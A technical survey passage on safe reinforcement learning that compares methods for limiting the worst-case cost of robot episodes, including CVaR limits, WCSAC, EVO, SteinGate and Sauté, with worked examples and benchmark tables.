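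The same incentive applies within an episode. After the robot's 26th unsafe step, the episode counts as a violation, and more unsafe steps don't increase the indicator cost. If this happens at step 300, the robot can drive through hazards for the remaining 700 steps with no further penalty. The indicator cost requires the state to include the cost so far, so the policy's actions can also depend on whether the robot has reached this point.

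Canary is less prone to this problem because each additional unsafe step increases C² by more than the previous one, and because the Cantelli condition, when it holds, also limits CVaR.

Jung and colleagues accept that the right measure depends on its purpose. In their example, an insurer setting a premium needs to know the average size of the worst losses, while a company developing self-driving cars needs a guarantee on the probability of an accident. A probability limit suits the second case if the damage is complete once the cost passes d, as when a robot's motor burns out. If a cost of 260 does more harm than a cost of 26, the limit also has to depend on how high the cost is in the worst episodes.

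## Limits on the average cost of the worst episodes

A limit on CVaR controls both how often episodes exceed the budget and how far they exceed it. It applies the budget to the mean cost of the worst share α of episodes instead of the mean of all episodes:

**CVaR at α ≤ d.**

With d = 25 and α = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes may cost at most 25 on average.

### What the limit guarantees

The violation probability can then be at most α. If more than a tenth of episodes had costs over 25, the worst tenth would contain only such episodes, and its average would be above 25. In PointGoal1, where costs are whole numbers, this limit allows a violation probability of at most 9.6%. A policy reaches that maximum if 9.6% of its episodes have a cost of 26 and the rest have a cost of zero, because the worst tenth then includes a few zero-cost episodes that bring its average down to 25.

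Meeting a probability limit does not guarantee a low CVaR. The policy that has a cost of 25 in nine episodes out of ten and 1,000 in the other meets a 10% probability limit, but its CVaR at 0.1 is 1,000.

A CVaR limit also restrains severity. Take a smaller share β of the very worst episodes. They add β × CVaR at β to the total cost of the worst share α, and the other episodes in that group add at least zero. Therefore

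**CVaR at β ≤ αd / β.**

With d = 25 and α = 0.1, the worst 1% of episodes can have an average cost of at most 250, and a cost of 1,000 can occur in at most one episode in 400. A limit of 25 on the overall mean would allow that cost in up to one episode in 40.

A CVaR limit at α = 0.1 applies to the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes, so low-cost episodes within that group can still offset high-cost ones. A policy that costs 250 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest has a CVaR of 25 at this level, which satisfies a limit of 25. At α = 0.01 its CVaR is 250, so the same limit would rule it out.

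Unlike the probability limit, the CVaR limit makes the robot's fast policy (cost 100, reward 20) a better choice than its reckless one (cost 1,000, reward 30). When a tenth of episodes could exceed the budget by any amount, the robot earned more by using the reckless policy in those episodes and the cautious one (cost 0, reward 10) in the rest. Under the CVaR limit, it can use the fast policy in 2.5% of episodes, for an average reward of 10.25, or the reckless one in 0.25%, for 10.05. Both rewards are lower than the 12.5 it could earn under the mean limit.

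### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Computing CVaR directly means first finding which episodes belong to the worst share, and that group changes whenever the policy changes. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev avoided this step in 2000 with a formula that uses a trial cost level, η:

**CVaR at α = the minimum over η of η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α.**

The table shows its value at α = 0.2 for the ten-episode policy, whose costs are 0, 0, 0, 4, 8, 12, 20, 30, 46 and 110.

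| Trial level, η | Costs above η exceed it by | Mean excess over all ten | η + mean excess / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10, 26, 90 | 12.6 | 83 |
| 30 | 16, 80 | 9.6 | 78 |
| 40 | 6, 70 | 7.6 | 78 |
| 46 | 64 | 6.4 | 78 |
| 60 | 50 | 5.0 | 85 |

The minimum is 78, which is the mean of the two worst costs, 46 and 110. Raising η by 1 adds 1 to the first term and reduces the second by P(C > η)/α. The sum therefore falls while the share of episodes that cost more than η exceeds α, so the minimum lies at the quantile, VaR. In a small sample, a range of η values can give the same minimum, as those from 30 to 46 do here.

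Any other η gives a result that is too high, never too low. A policy therefore satisfies the CVaR limit exactly when some η satisfies

**E[max(C − η, 0)] ≤ α(d − η).**

For a fixed η, this is an expected-cost constraint with the excess over η as the cost. At η = 0 it becomes E[C] ≤ αd, the strict limit on the mean from Markov's inequality. Other values of η allow some policies that this limit rules out. For example, with d = 25 and α = 0.1, a policy that always costs 10 exceeds the strict limit of 2.5 but satisfies the constraint at η = 10, where its excess is zero.

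Chow, Ghavamzadeh and Janson (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed learning algorithms for limits on CVaR and for limits on the violation probability. They derived the gradient of the Lagrangian for these problems and used it in policy-gradient and actor-critic methods, which lower the Lagrangian by changing the policy and raise it by changing the multiplier. For an agent that maximises reward, the corresponding expression is

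**E[R] − λ(η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α − d).**

Training can then adjust three quantities together:

- The policy changes to raise reward and to make episodes that cost more than η less likely, in proportion to their excess.
- The level η rises if more than a share α of recent episodes cost more than η, and falls if fewer do.
- The multiplier λ rises if the estimated CVaR is above d and falls if it is below.

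Within an episode, unsafe steps carry no penalty until the total cost reaches η. With η = 20 and α = 0.1, the first 20 unsafe steps add no penalty, and each later one adds 10λ. The policy's state must therefore include the cost accumulated so far, as it must under a probability limit. But here unsafe steps still add to the penalty after the total exceeds η, so the robot still has a reason to avoid hazards.

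Tangri and Calliess note that the Lagrangian approach of Chow and colleagues does not guarantee safety during training. The approach also has to estimate the excess from sampled episodes, most of which cost less than η.

### WCSAC and the normal approximation

Yang and colleagues considered it too expensive to compute CVaR by sampling long episodes. Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), instead estimates the mean and variance of future cost and assumes that the cost follows a normal distribution. It replaces the single cost critic of SAC-Lagrangian with two networks:

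1. One network learns the mean future cost, Q, from each state and action, as an ordinary cost critic does.
2. The other learns the variance, V. It equals γ² times the sum of two parts: the average variance still to come from the next state, and the variance of the mean costs of the possible next states.
3. The algorithm combines the two into an estimate of CVaR, **Γ = Q + k√V**, where k depends only on α.
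4. The policy update maximises predicted reward minus λΓ, where SAC-Lagrangian would use λQ.
5. The multiplier λ rises when the average of Γ over stored states is above d, and falls when it is below.

The constant k is φ(z)/α, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α and φ is the normal density. k is 0.20 at α = 0.9, 0.80 at α = 0.5, 1.75 at α = 0.1 and 2.67 at α = 0.01. At α = 1, k is zero, so WCSAC would limit the mean cost.

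If a left turn at a junction always leads to a cost of 0, a right turn always leads to a cost of 100, and both are equally likely, then Q and √V are both 50 (without discounting). At α = 0.1, the estimate is 50 + 1.75 × 50, or about 138. This is too high, because no episode costs more than 100. For distributions with a heavier tail, the formula gives an estimate that is too low.

| Distribution of C | Mean | Standard deviation | Normal estimate of CVaR at 0.1 | Actual CVaR at 0.1 |
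|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100, equally likely | 50 | 50 | 138 | 100 |
| Uniform from 0 to 50 | 25 | 14 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Exponential | 25 | 25 | 69 | 83 |
| Ten-episode policy | 23 | 32 | 80 | 110 |
| 90 at cost 0, 10 at cost 100 | 10 | 30 | 63 | 100 |

At α = 0.1, the 90/10 policy has the largest CVaR possible for its mean and standard deviation, which is three standard deviations above the mean. At α = 0.01, the largest possible CVaR is almost ten standard deviations above the mean, while the normal formula gives only 2.67. The normal approximation can therefore underestimate CVaR by more as α gets smaller.

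The multiplier update introduces a separate error. Yang and colleagues define safety as a limit on Γ at every step, but the update adjusts a single λ using only the average of Γ over states. Suppose the starting situation determines the cost under the 90/10 policy. A perfect critic would predict 0 in 90% of starting situations and 100 in the rest, with no variance in either. The average of Γ over these situations is 10, so with a budget of 25, λ would decrease even though the CVaR over all episodes is 100.

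### WCSAC's results

Yang and colleagues tested three versions of WCSAC on the task where SAC-Lagrangian had met the mean limit of 15 even though its worst tenth of episodes averaged 141.8. For the evaluation, they again pooled 300 episodes from three trained policies.

| Algorithm | Mean cost | Mean of worst half | Mean of worst tenth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
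| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

Only the version trained at α = 0.1 brought the worst tenth of episodes within the budget. Its return was −0.43, compared with 0.97 for SAC without a cost limit and 0.84 for CPO. The task subtracts 0.2 from the reward at every step, so a long detour can make the total negative. Plots of the robot's paths show that this version kept well away from the hazard, while the α = 0.9 version took a shorter route that still carried some risk.

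Under WCSAC, the mean cost was 1.4 and the worst tenth of episodes averaged 14.3, so that tenth accounted for essentially all of the cost, as it did under SAC-Lagrangian. WCSAC succeeded by lowering cost overall, and the shape of the tail hardly changed. By Markov's inequality, a mean of at most 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 is enough to guarantee the same CVaR limit of 15, and WCSAC's mean was only just below that. An ordinary limit of 1.5 on the mean might therefore have worked as well on this task, though the experiment did not include one.

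Some of the improvement may also come from differences between training runs. At α = 0.9, the normal formula adds only a fifth of a standard deviation to the mean, so the constraint is close to SAC-Lagrangian's. Yet the mean cost was less than a third of SAC-Lagrangian's, and the return was higher. At α = 0.5, the worst half of episodes had an average cost of 3.6, also far below the limit of 15.

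In experiments by Gao and colleagues on two other tasks, the car-driving task CarCircle1 and the HalfCheetah running task, even WCSAC's average cost went well over the budget. They attribute this to WCSAC's neglect of extreme samples.

### Fitting the tail separately

Extreme value theory offers a way to model the tail without assuming a shape for the whole distribution. The usual method starts from a high threshold u and considers only the excesses, C − u, of the episodes that cost more than u. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises:

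**P(C − u > y, given C > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).**

The scale σ determines how large the excesses typically are, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the probability of larger ones falls. At ξ = 0 the distribution is exponential. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a maximum cost. The variance is infinite when ξ is at least 0.5, and the mean is also infinite when ξ is at least 1.

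The fitted curve can extend beyond the observed costs. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, give the resulting formula for CVaR. With s = P(C > u)/α, it is

**CVaR at α ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ],**

or u + σ(1 + log s) when ξ = 0. The formula applies when fewer than a share P(C > u) of episodes belong to the tail of interest, so that s is above 1.

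Suppose 5% of episodes cost more than 50, and σ is 20. The estimates then depend heavily on ξ.

| Shape, ξ | CVaR at 0.01 | CVaR at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 148 |
| 0.2 | 122 | 223 |
| 0.4 | 159 | 398 |

Pérez Mendoza and Godin describe a trade-off in choosing the threshold. A higher threshold makes the generalised Pareto distribution a more accurate approximation of the excesses, but leaves fewer of them from which to estimate σ and ξ.

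### Extreme Value Policy Optimization

Gao and colleagues use this distribution to add a safety margin to CPO. Each round of their algorithm, Extreme Value Policy Optimization (EVO), works as follows:

1. It runs the current policy and estimates the mean cost.
2. It collects the costs above the mean and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to their excesses by maximum likelihood.
3. It takes a quantile of the fitted excesses, q, and requires **E[C] + q ≤ d**.
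4. It updates the policy within a trust region, as CPO does.
5. When it replays stored experience, it chooses samples with extreme rewards or costs more often.

The mean cost of the ten-episode policy is 23, and three episodes exceed it, by 7, 23 and 87. If q is the middle excess, 23, the left side of the constraint is 23 + 23 = 46, which is the policy's VaR at 0.1. EVO therefore limits an estimated quantile, not CVaR. An episode beyond the quantile can influence the fit, but the constraint doesn't limit that episode's cost.

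Using the mean as the threshold weakens the link to extreme value theory, which concerns high thresholds. For many cost distributions, between a third and two thirds of episodes are above the mean. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme and ordinary costs are close together, and suggest transforming the costs to separate them.

They also add costs from earlier policies to the fit. If the new policy is half as likely as the old one to take an action, they halve the stored cost. Ordinary importance sampling would keep the cost and halve its weight in the estimate. Both approaches give the same mean, but halving the cost changes the tail, because a rare cost of 100 would enter the fit as a cost of 50 that is twice as common.

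EVO raises its quantile level q when the mean cost is above the budget d and lowers it when the mean is below d. If the mean stays within budget for long enough, q falls to zero and the constraint becomes the ordinary limit on the mean. A designer therefore can't set a violation probability of, say, 5% and expect the algorithm to maintain it.

### How strong EVO's guarantees are

Gao and colleagues describe EVO as a method with zero constraint violations. Their theorem about policy updates, however, bounds the expected cost:

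**E[C] after the update ≤ d − q + CPO's error term.**

If q is at least as large as the error term, the new policy's mean cost is within the budget. This improves on CPO's guarantee, but single episodes can still exceed the budget.

A second theorem states that EVO has a lower violation probability than a method that limits the mean. Its proof assumes that the estimated quantile is within the budget after the update. But the first theorem uses the margin q to absorb that update's error. In the worst case, the error uses up the whole margin, leaving none to reduce violations.

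Their third theorem, on the precision of the quantile estimate, has a similar weakness. It shows that EVO's estimate has lower variance than one made from all episodes, but it assumes that both methods use the same number of samples, even though EVO can use only the episodes above the mean. If half of all episodes cost more than the mean and the quantile is the cost that 1% of episodes exceed, the theorem's formulas put EVO's variance at about half of the other method's. When both methods start from the same episodes, EVO's variance is only about 1% lower.

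The experiments used six random seeds per method and a cost budget of 25. Gao and colleagues present plots as evidence of zero violations, but these show the average episode cost during training, so a curve below 25 doesn't rule out violations in individual episodes. They did count single-episode violations in another measure, the average return divided by the violation rate plus a small constant. EVO scored highest on seven of eight tasks, but either high returns or few violations can raise this ratio, and Gao and colleagues don't report the violation rates separately.

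In a later comparison by Chemingui and colleagues, about 99% of EVO's episodes in the last fifth of training were within budget on four navigation tasks. This result supports the practical claim better and shows that EVO can be effective, even though its theorems do not explain why.

Gao and colleagues used only 20 samples for the fit in their main experiments. The standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ from k excesses is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, or about 0.27 for 20 excesses when ξ is 0.2. Values of 0 and 0.4 are both within one standard error of 0.2, and in the earlier example the CVaR at 0.001 is 148 when ξ is 0 and 398 when ξ is 0.4. When Gao and colleagues varied the sample size, 10 samples were enough on one task, but on PointGoal1, EVO consistently met the limit only with more than 20.

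Other tests suggest that both main components help. Replacing the fitted quantile with a constant one kept cost within the limit but reduced the return, and removing the priority for extreme samples worsened performance. The extra computation increased training time on PointGoal1 from 11.5 to about 12 hours, and fitting the distributions took only a few seconds.

### SteinGate

SteinGate avoids fitting the tail. Chemingui and colleagues compare recent episode costs with a reference distribution that a designer considers safe, and use the result to decide whether the next update should pursue reward or reduce cost:

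1. The algorithm divides each episode's cost by d and replaces any result above 1 with 1.
2. It compares the share of zero-cost episodes with the reference share and records any shortfall. It also records any excess in the share of episodes at 1.
3. It measures how far the costs between 0 and 1 depart from the reference distribution.
4. It adds a weighted sum of these differences to the risk under the reference distribution, which gives an upper estimate of the policy's risk.
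5. If the estimate is at most 0.1, the update raises reward. Otherwise, a recovery update lowers cost and ignores reward.

A Lagrangian method would instead combine reward and cost in every update. Here, a high reward cannot outweigh a failed safety check.

For costs between 0 and 1, the default reference is a Beta(2, 5) distribution, which has a mean of 2/7, or about 7 unsafe steps under a budget of 25. The comparison relies on Stein's identity. If x follows a density p, then for any suitable smooth function f, the average of

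**f′(x) + f(x) × (log p)′(x)**

is zero. For Beta(2, 5) and f(x) = x(1 − x), the expression simplifies to 2 − 7x, so its average over the observed costs is zero only if their mean is 2/7. Other functions test other features of the distribution. The kernelised Stein discrepancy combines many such functions into one number, and it needs only the observed costs and the slope of log p.

This measure also reacts to harmless differences. If every episode had 1 unsafe step, the costs would be safer than the reference but would not match it. The algorithm therefore uses the observed risk directly when almost no episode in a batch violates the budget and the observed risk is no higher than the reference risk.

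The extra rule may matter more than the comparison. The algorithm measures risk with a smoothed step function whose published settings are 0.5 and 0.02. If these are the centre and width of the step, the risk is roughly the share of episodes that use more than half the budget. Under Beta(2, 5) that share is about 11%, already above the threshold of 0.1. The Stein estimate could then never permit a reward update, so every reward update would depend on the extra rule, which simply counts costly episodes.

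Chemingui and colleagues prove that their estimate is an upper bound on the true risk if the weight on the differences is at least 1. Their published default weight for costs between 0 and 1 is 0.1, so the proof doesn't cover it.

### What clipping removes

SteinGate replaces every cost above the budget with the budget, so episodes with costs of 25, 26 and 1,000 all count as 1 in its safety check. Chemingui and colleagues chose this because they consider going over budget more important than the exact amount. Like the probability limits in the previous section, SteinGate therefore checks how often episodes exceed the budget, not by how much. If two policies each went over in 5% of episodes and their other costs were the same, both would pass or both would fail, even if one went over by a single step and the other by hundreds.

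The severity of a violation may still affect a recovery update, which aims to lower cost, but it does not affect when recovery begins. Chemingui and colleagues report that their method reduces both the frequency and severity of violations, but they measure average cost and the share of episodes within budget, neither of which isolates the cost of the worst episodes.

Clipping does make the check more stable, because it limits the effect of any one extreme episode. Chemingui and colleagues used only 16 episodes per update on the goal tasks. On CarGoal1, a version of PointGoal1 with a car, the method kept cost within the limit with 8, 16 or 32 episodes, although costs varied more with 8. But a batch of 16 can easily miss rare violations. If 5% of episodes exceed the budget, 44% of such batches contain no episode that does.

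### Fewer informative episodes as α shrinks

Every method that estimates the tail from episodes has less data as α becomes smaller. Tangri and Calliess showed that the relative variance of a CVaR estimate is proportional to 1/(αN), so reducing α from 0.1 to 0.001 requires 100 times as many episodes for the same relative precision. The table shows how many episodes an algorithm would need for the worst share to contain 20 of them.

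| α | Episodes per estimate | Steps in PointGoal1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 20 million |

Gao et al. and Chemingui et al. each trained for 10 million steps in total, so a single estimate of this quality at α = 0.001 would take twice that many steps.

Tangri and Calliess measured the effect on IcyLake, the small grid task. As the allowed violation probability fell, the relative variance grew for the CVaR constraint and its gradient but stayed about the same for their Cantelli condition. This held even though the algorithms used critics, which the theoretical analysis leaves out.

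Poor estimates can prevent an algorithm from enforcing its limit. Any policy that meets a CVaR limit at α = 0.02 exceeds the budget in at most 2% of episodes. Tangri and Calliess trained policies under this limit with CPPO, a version of PPO that applies a Lagrange multiplier to CVaR. On average, these policies exceeded the budget in 4.8% of episodes on EcoAnt, 4.5% on PointGoal and 35.4% on IcyLake, where PPO without any limit exceeded it in 30.8%. The CPPO policies must have broken the CVaR limit, so the failures came from the training rather than the choice of constraint.

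Extreme value theory can help when data are plentiful but the relevant tail is very thin. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained neural networks to hedge a call option by trading the underlying stock to offset the option's payout. The stock started at 100 and the option paid only if the price ended above 140, so large losses came mainly from rare upward jumps. The networks were trained to minimise CVaR at α = 0.001 rather than keep it within a budget, but the estimation problem is the same.

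One set of networks used the average of the worst 0.1% of simulated losses. The other used the generalised Pareto formula, with a threshold between the 80th and 99th percentiles chosen by a series of statistical tests of fit. If no threshold passed, the algorithm used the average of the worst 0.1% instead. A threshold in this range is closer to the theory than EVO's threshold at the mean, and even with 50,000 simulated price paths it leaves at least 500 losses above the threshold to fit.

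In four training runs, the generalised Pareto version reduced CVaR faster over roughly the first 15 of 50 passes and varied less between runs. After about 20 passes, the two versions had similar CVaR. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested trained networks on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes.

| Test paths | Hedging loss | Ordinary CVaR estimate | Generalised Pareto estimate |
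|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| | 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| | Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| Extreme only | Mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| | 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| | Maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The fitted tail made almost no difference on ordinary paths but cut the mean loss on extreme ones by 43%. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that overall risk did not fall by as much, because the test on extreme paths includes only rare market outcomes. The advantage remained when they trained with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 or 400,000 paths, and larger samples did not consistently improve either version.

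Simulated price paths take much less computation than robot episodes. Each path has 63 trading days, and the algorithm uses the whole sample for every update. In PointGoal1, 50,000 episodes would take 50 million steps, so one update would need five times as many steps as EVO or SteinGate used in all of training.

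## What it costs to bring the tail within the budget

Limits on a quantile or on CVaR rely on estimates of rare, high-cost episodes. A simpler option is to train with a lower limit on the mean. Another simple option is to include the remaining budget in the policy's input and penalise the policy once the budget is used up. Neither needs those estimates, but both reduce reward, by an amount that varies greatly between tasks.

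### Training to a lower mean budget

A mean cost of at most 2.5 guarantees that the worst tenth of episodes average at most 25, and any algorithm for expected-cost limits can aim for that mean. The designer trains the algorithm with a lower budget, d′, and keeps d = 25 for evaluation.

A very low d′ also rules out harmless policies. The robot has a cautious policy (cost 0, reward 10) and a fast one (cost 100, reward 20). If it also had a steady policy with a cost of 10 and a reward of 15 in every episode, a d′ of 2.5 would let it follow that policy in only a quarter of episodes. With the cautious policy in the rest, its average reward would be 11.25. A limit of 25 on each episode would let it follow the steady policy every time and earn 15.

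A less strict d′ can be enough if costs vary little between episodes. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with d′ set to 25, 10 and 5 on two running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They ran each setting once. The last column of the table gives the highest return among policies with a CVaR at 0.1 of at most 25.

| Algorithm | Task | Return at d′ = 25 (three runs) | CVaR at d′ = 25 (three runs) | Best tail-safe return (one run) |
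|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | HalfCheetah | 3,255 | 597 | 1,693, at d′ = 10 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Hopper | 1,164 | 97 | 1,000, at d′ = 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | HalfCheetah | 3,146 | 581 | None |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Hopper | 517 | 18 | 1,319, at d′ = 5 |

Limits of 10 and 5 are both too high for Markov's inequality to guarantee a safe tail, so the safe tails depended on how costs happened to vary. On Hopper, bringing the tail within the budget reduced reward little or not at all. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian lost about half of its return, but its three runs at d′ = 25 had a standard deviation of 2,757, so the single run at d′ = 10 is weak evidence of the size of the loss.

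Tetteh and Fleming report no such runs on navigation tasks. The closest evidence comes from Chemingui and colleagues, who trained SteinGate on PointGoal1 with budgets of 40, 25 and 10. Return fell each time they tightened the budget, and with a budget of 10 the mean cost fluctuated around the limit.

### Putting the unspent budget in the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim to keep every episode within budget. They give the policy an extra input, z, which is the fraction of the budget not yet spent. Without discounting, as in their experiments, it follows

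**z₀ = 1 and z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t / d.**

The agent earns its usual reward while z is at least zero. Once z is negative, it receives a fixed penalty, −n, at every remaining step instead. Here is an invented episode with d = 25.

| Step | Event | Unsafe steps so far | z | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Episode starts | 0 | 1 | Usual |
| 100 | Robot has clipped one hazard | 5 | 0.8 | Usual |
| 300 | Robot has crossed a second hazard | 20 | 0.2 | Usual |
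| 399 | Robot is partway through a shortcut | 25 | 0 | Usual |
| 400 | Robot is still in the shortcut | 26 | −0.04 | −n on each remaining step |

If the shortcut requires ten unsafe steps, a policy that receives z can learn to take it when z = 0.8 and avoid it when z = 0.2.

Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty, any optimal policy with a finite score stays within budget with probability 1. As a finite penalty n grows, the best achievable score approaches the score for the infinite penalty. Training needs a finite n. On a task with a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes far over budget, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased that number again. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems.

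The fixed penalty has two weaknesses. It punishes late violations lightly, because an agent that exceeds its budget at step 990 receives the penalty for about 10 steps, compared with about 600 if it does so at step 400. And once z is negative, the robot gains nothing by leaving a hazard, which is also true under a probability limit. Jiang and colleagues avoid the second problem by making the penalty depend on cost. In the episode above, their rule would subtract 26λ at the 26th unsafe step and another λ at each later one.

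The extra input, z, matters most when episodes differ. When Sootla and colleagues removed z from the double-pendulum policy but kept the penalty, the policy left much of its budget unused and did much worse at the task. Removing z made little difference on a single pendulum that always started from nearly the same position, because the agent had used about the same amount of its budget by any given step of every episode.

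With z, all test episodes on the single pendulum stayed within budget. On a Safety Gym task with a budget of 20, a few exceeded it. Most episodes earned as much reward as those of TRPO-Lagrangian, but in a few the robot prioritized safety over the task, which lowered the average reward.

An example from Jiang and colleagues shows how much a limit on every episode can reduce reward. A robot chooses among three routes. Two each cost 5 and earn 8, the third costs 3 and earns 3, and the limit is 4. If every episode must meet the limit, the robot always takes the third route and earns 3. If only the mean cost must meet it, the robot can take a costly route half the time and earn 5.5 on average. (The paper reports a reward of 4 under the mean limit, because it compares policies that choose each costly route exactly a tenth of the time.) All the extra reward comes from episodes over the limit. The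 stricter policy is too conservative, as the paper calls it, only if low-cost episodes can make up for high-cost ones.

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) proposes a training schedule called Simmer, which starts with a strict budget and raises it towards the target. It starts low because lower budgets had led to smaller bursts of cost early in training. On Safety Gym tasks, the budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Other versions also lower the budget when measured cost is too high. On the single pendulum, Simmer reduced the number of training episodes over budget, though an initial burst remained. Simmer needs more data than training at one budget, since the agent in effect learns a series of policies.

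### A comparison on four navigation tasks

Chemingui and colleagues compared CPO, Sauté and Simmer with two methods that respond to the distribution of episode costs, EVO and SteinGate. They trained each method with six random seeds for 10 million steps, with a budget of 25. The tables show the share of episodes within budget during the last 20% of training, and the average return of those episodes alone.

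| Method | PointGoal1: within budget | PointGoal1: return | CarGoal1: within budget | CarGoal1: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 26% | 19.2 | 26% | 22.9 |
| Sauté | 56% | 14.3 | 58% | 17.5 |
| Simmer | 86% | 12.3 | 70% | 15.6 |
| EVO | 99% | 3.7 | 100% | 3.2 |
| SteinGate | 99% | 9.8 | 100% | 12.7 |

| Method | PointCircle1: within budget | PointCircle1: return | CarCircle1: within budget | CarCircle1: return |
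|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 78% | 47.2 | 58% | 18.2 |
| Sauté | 99% | 41.3 | 100% | 14.3 |
| Simmer | 92% | 40.8 | 98% | 14.5 |
| EVO | 99% | 44.3 | 100% | 15.6 |
| SteinGate | 99% | 46.2 | 100% | 16.8 |

On PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, SteinGate earned 49% and 45% less reward than CPO. On the circle tasks, where the robot earns reward for following a circular path, it earned 2% and 8% less. According to *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), costs in the circle tasks come from crossing two boundary walls. In the goal tasks, hazards can lie between the robot and its goal.

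The figures for the goal tasks probably overstate how much return is lost by protecting single episodes. CPO's average return covers only the quarter of episodes that stayed within budget, and these may have had easier layouts. CPO's mean cost was also often close to or above the limit, so some of SteinGate's loss in return comes from meeting even the ordinary limit on expected cost.

EVO and SteinGate kept almost the same share of PointGoal1 episodes within budget, but SteinGate's return was more than twice EVO's. That level of compliance therefore does not require a return as low as EVO's, and a return higher than SteinGate's may also be possible.

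Settings also affected the ranking. Chemingui and colleagues used default settings for CPO, Sauté and Simmer. For EVO, they tried several values for the settings that its published code didn't document, and kept the combination that best balanced reward and safety. Sauté's 56% on PointGoal1 comes from one untuned version, and a different penalty might have done better.

The tail can still be unsafe when 99% of episodes stay within budget. On PointGoal1, 1.3% of SteinGate's episodes exceeded the budget. If the other episodes in the worst tenth cost 10 each, CVaR at 0.1 would be within the budget of 25 only if the violating episodes averaged no more than about 125. The comparison does not report the cost of the violating episodes.

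### Stronger constraints among dense hazards

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail directly. They tried four families of constraints in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1, with one seed for each configuration:

- Thirteen runs learned to predict whether the robot would enter an unsafe state. Some of them pursued reward only where the prediction was favourable.
- Four runs used Sauté's rule with different budgets and penalties.
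- Twelve runs adjusted SAC-Lagrangian's multiplier according to the highest cost in the last ten training episodes, or according to their mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
- Nine runs replaced the cost critic with one that predicts 32 quantiles of future cost, and penalised actions according to the highest of them.

All four families failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost increased, return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost above about 130, over five times the budget. On PointButton1, return stayed near zero and CVaR was between 200 and 420. Full test results exist for only 17 policies, none of which was tail-safe. All 17 are on PointGoal1, and one was trained without a constraint.

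This result does not show how much reward must be given up to bring the tail within budget, because the tested policies were not at the limit of what was possible. On PointGoal1, they earned almost no reward, and their worst episodes were still far over budget. Training had missed the obvious safe policy of standing still, which would also earn almost no reward but would incur no cost if the robot started outside the hazards.

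### Safe tails in running tasks

Tetteh and Fleming also tested their algorithm, OQ-SAC, on four running and four navigation tasks. It extends SAC mainly by penalising the average of the highest predicted cost quantiles, exploring actions that might combine high reward with low cost, and keeping the multiplier λ fixed during training.

On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, every OQ-SAC policy was tail-safe. On Walker2d, four of the five policies were tail-safe, and the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. On the navigation tasks, OQ-SAC's average CVaR ranged from 204 to 468 and its return never exceeded 4.6.

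The tail penalty was not essential to success on the running tasks. The table compares results for OQ-SAC and two simplified versions, averaged over three runs.

| Version | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah CVaR | Hopper return | Hopper CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| Penalty on mean cost | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| No special exploration | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |

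On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 3,146 and a cost CVaR of 581. The versions of OQ-SAC removed that tail but had 6% to 9% less return, and the full version used half as many training steps. On Hopper, the version of OQ-SAC that penalised mean cost had a higher return than either Lagrangian method did at a budget of 25.

A penalty on the mean may have been enough to bring the tail within budget because its multiplier was fixed. Unlike an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, a fixed λ keeps its full weight when the mean is within budget. Using one therefore resembles training to a lower budget, and both methods produced safe tails by reducing cost overall.

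A limit designed for the tail did not always give better results. WCSAC, which penalises an estimate of CVaR, was tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a return of 2,756. It was also tail-safe on Ant, but its return there was −683. On Hopper, its CVaR was 180.

### Testing the explanation

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an algorithm can control the tail when a policy often produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In tests of 200 episodes each, OQ-SAC policies stayed within budget in 100% of episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, with high returns. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but these made up only 7% of the total.

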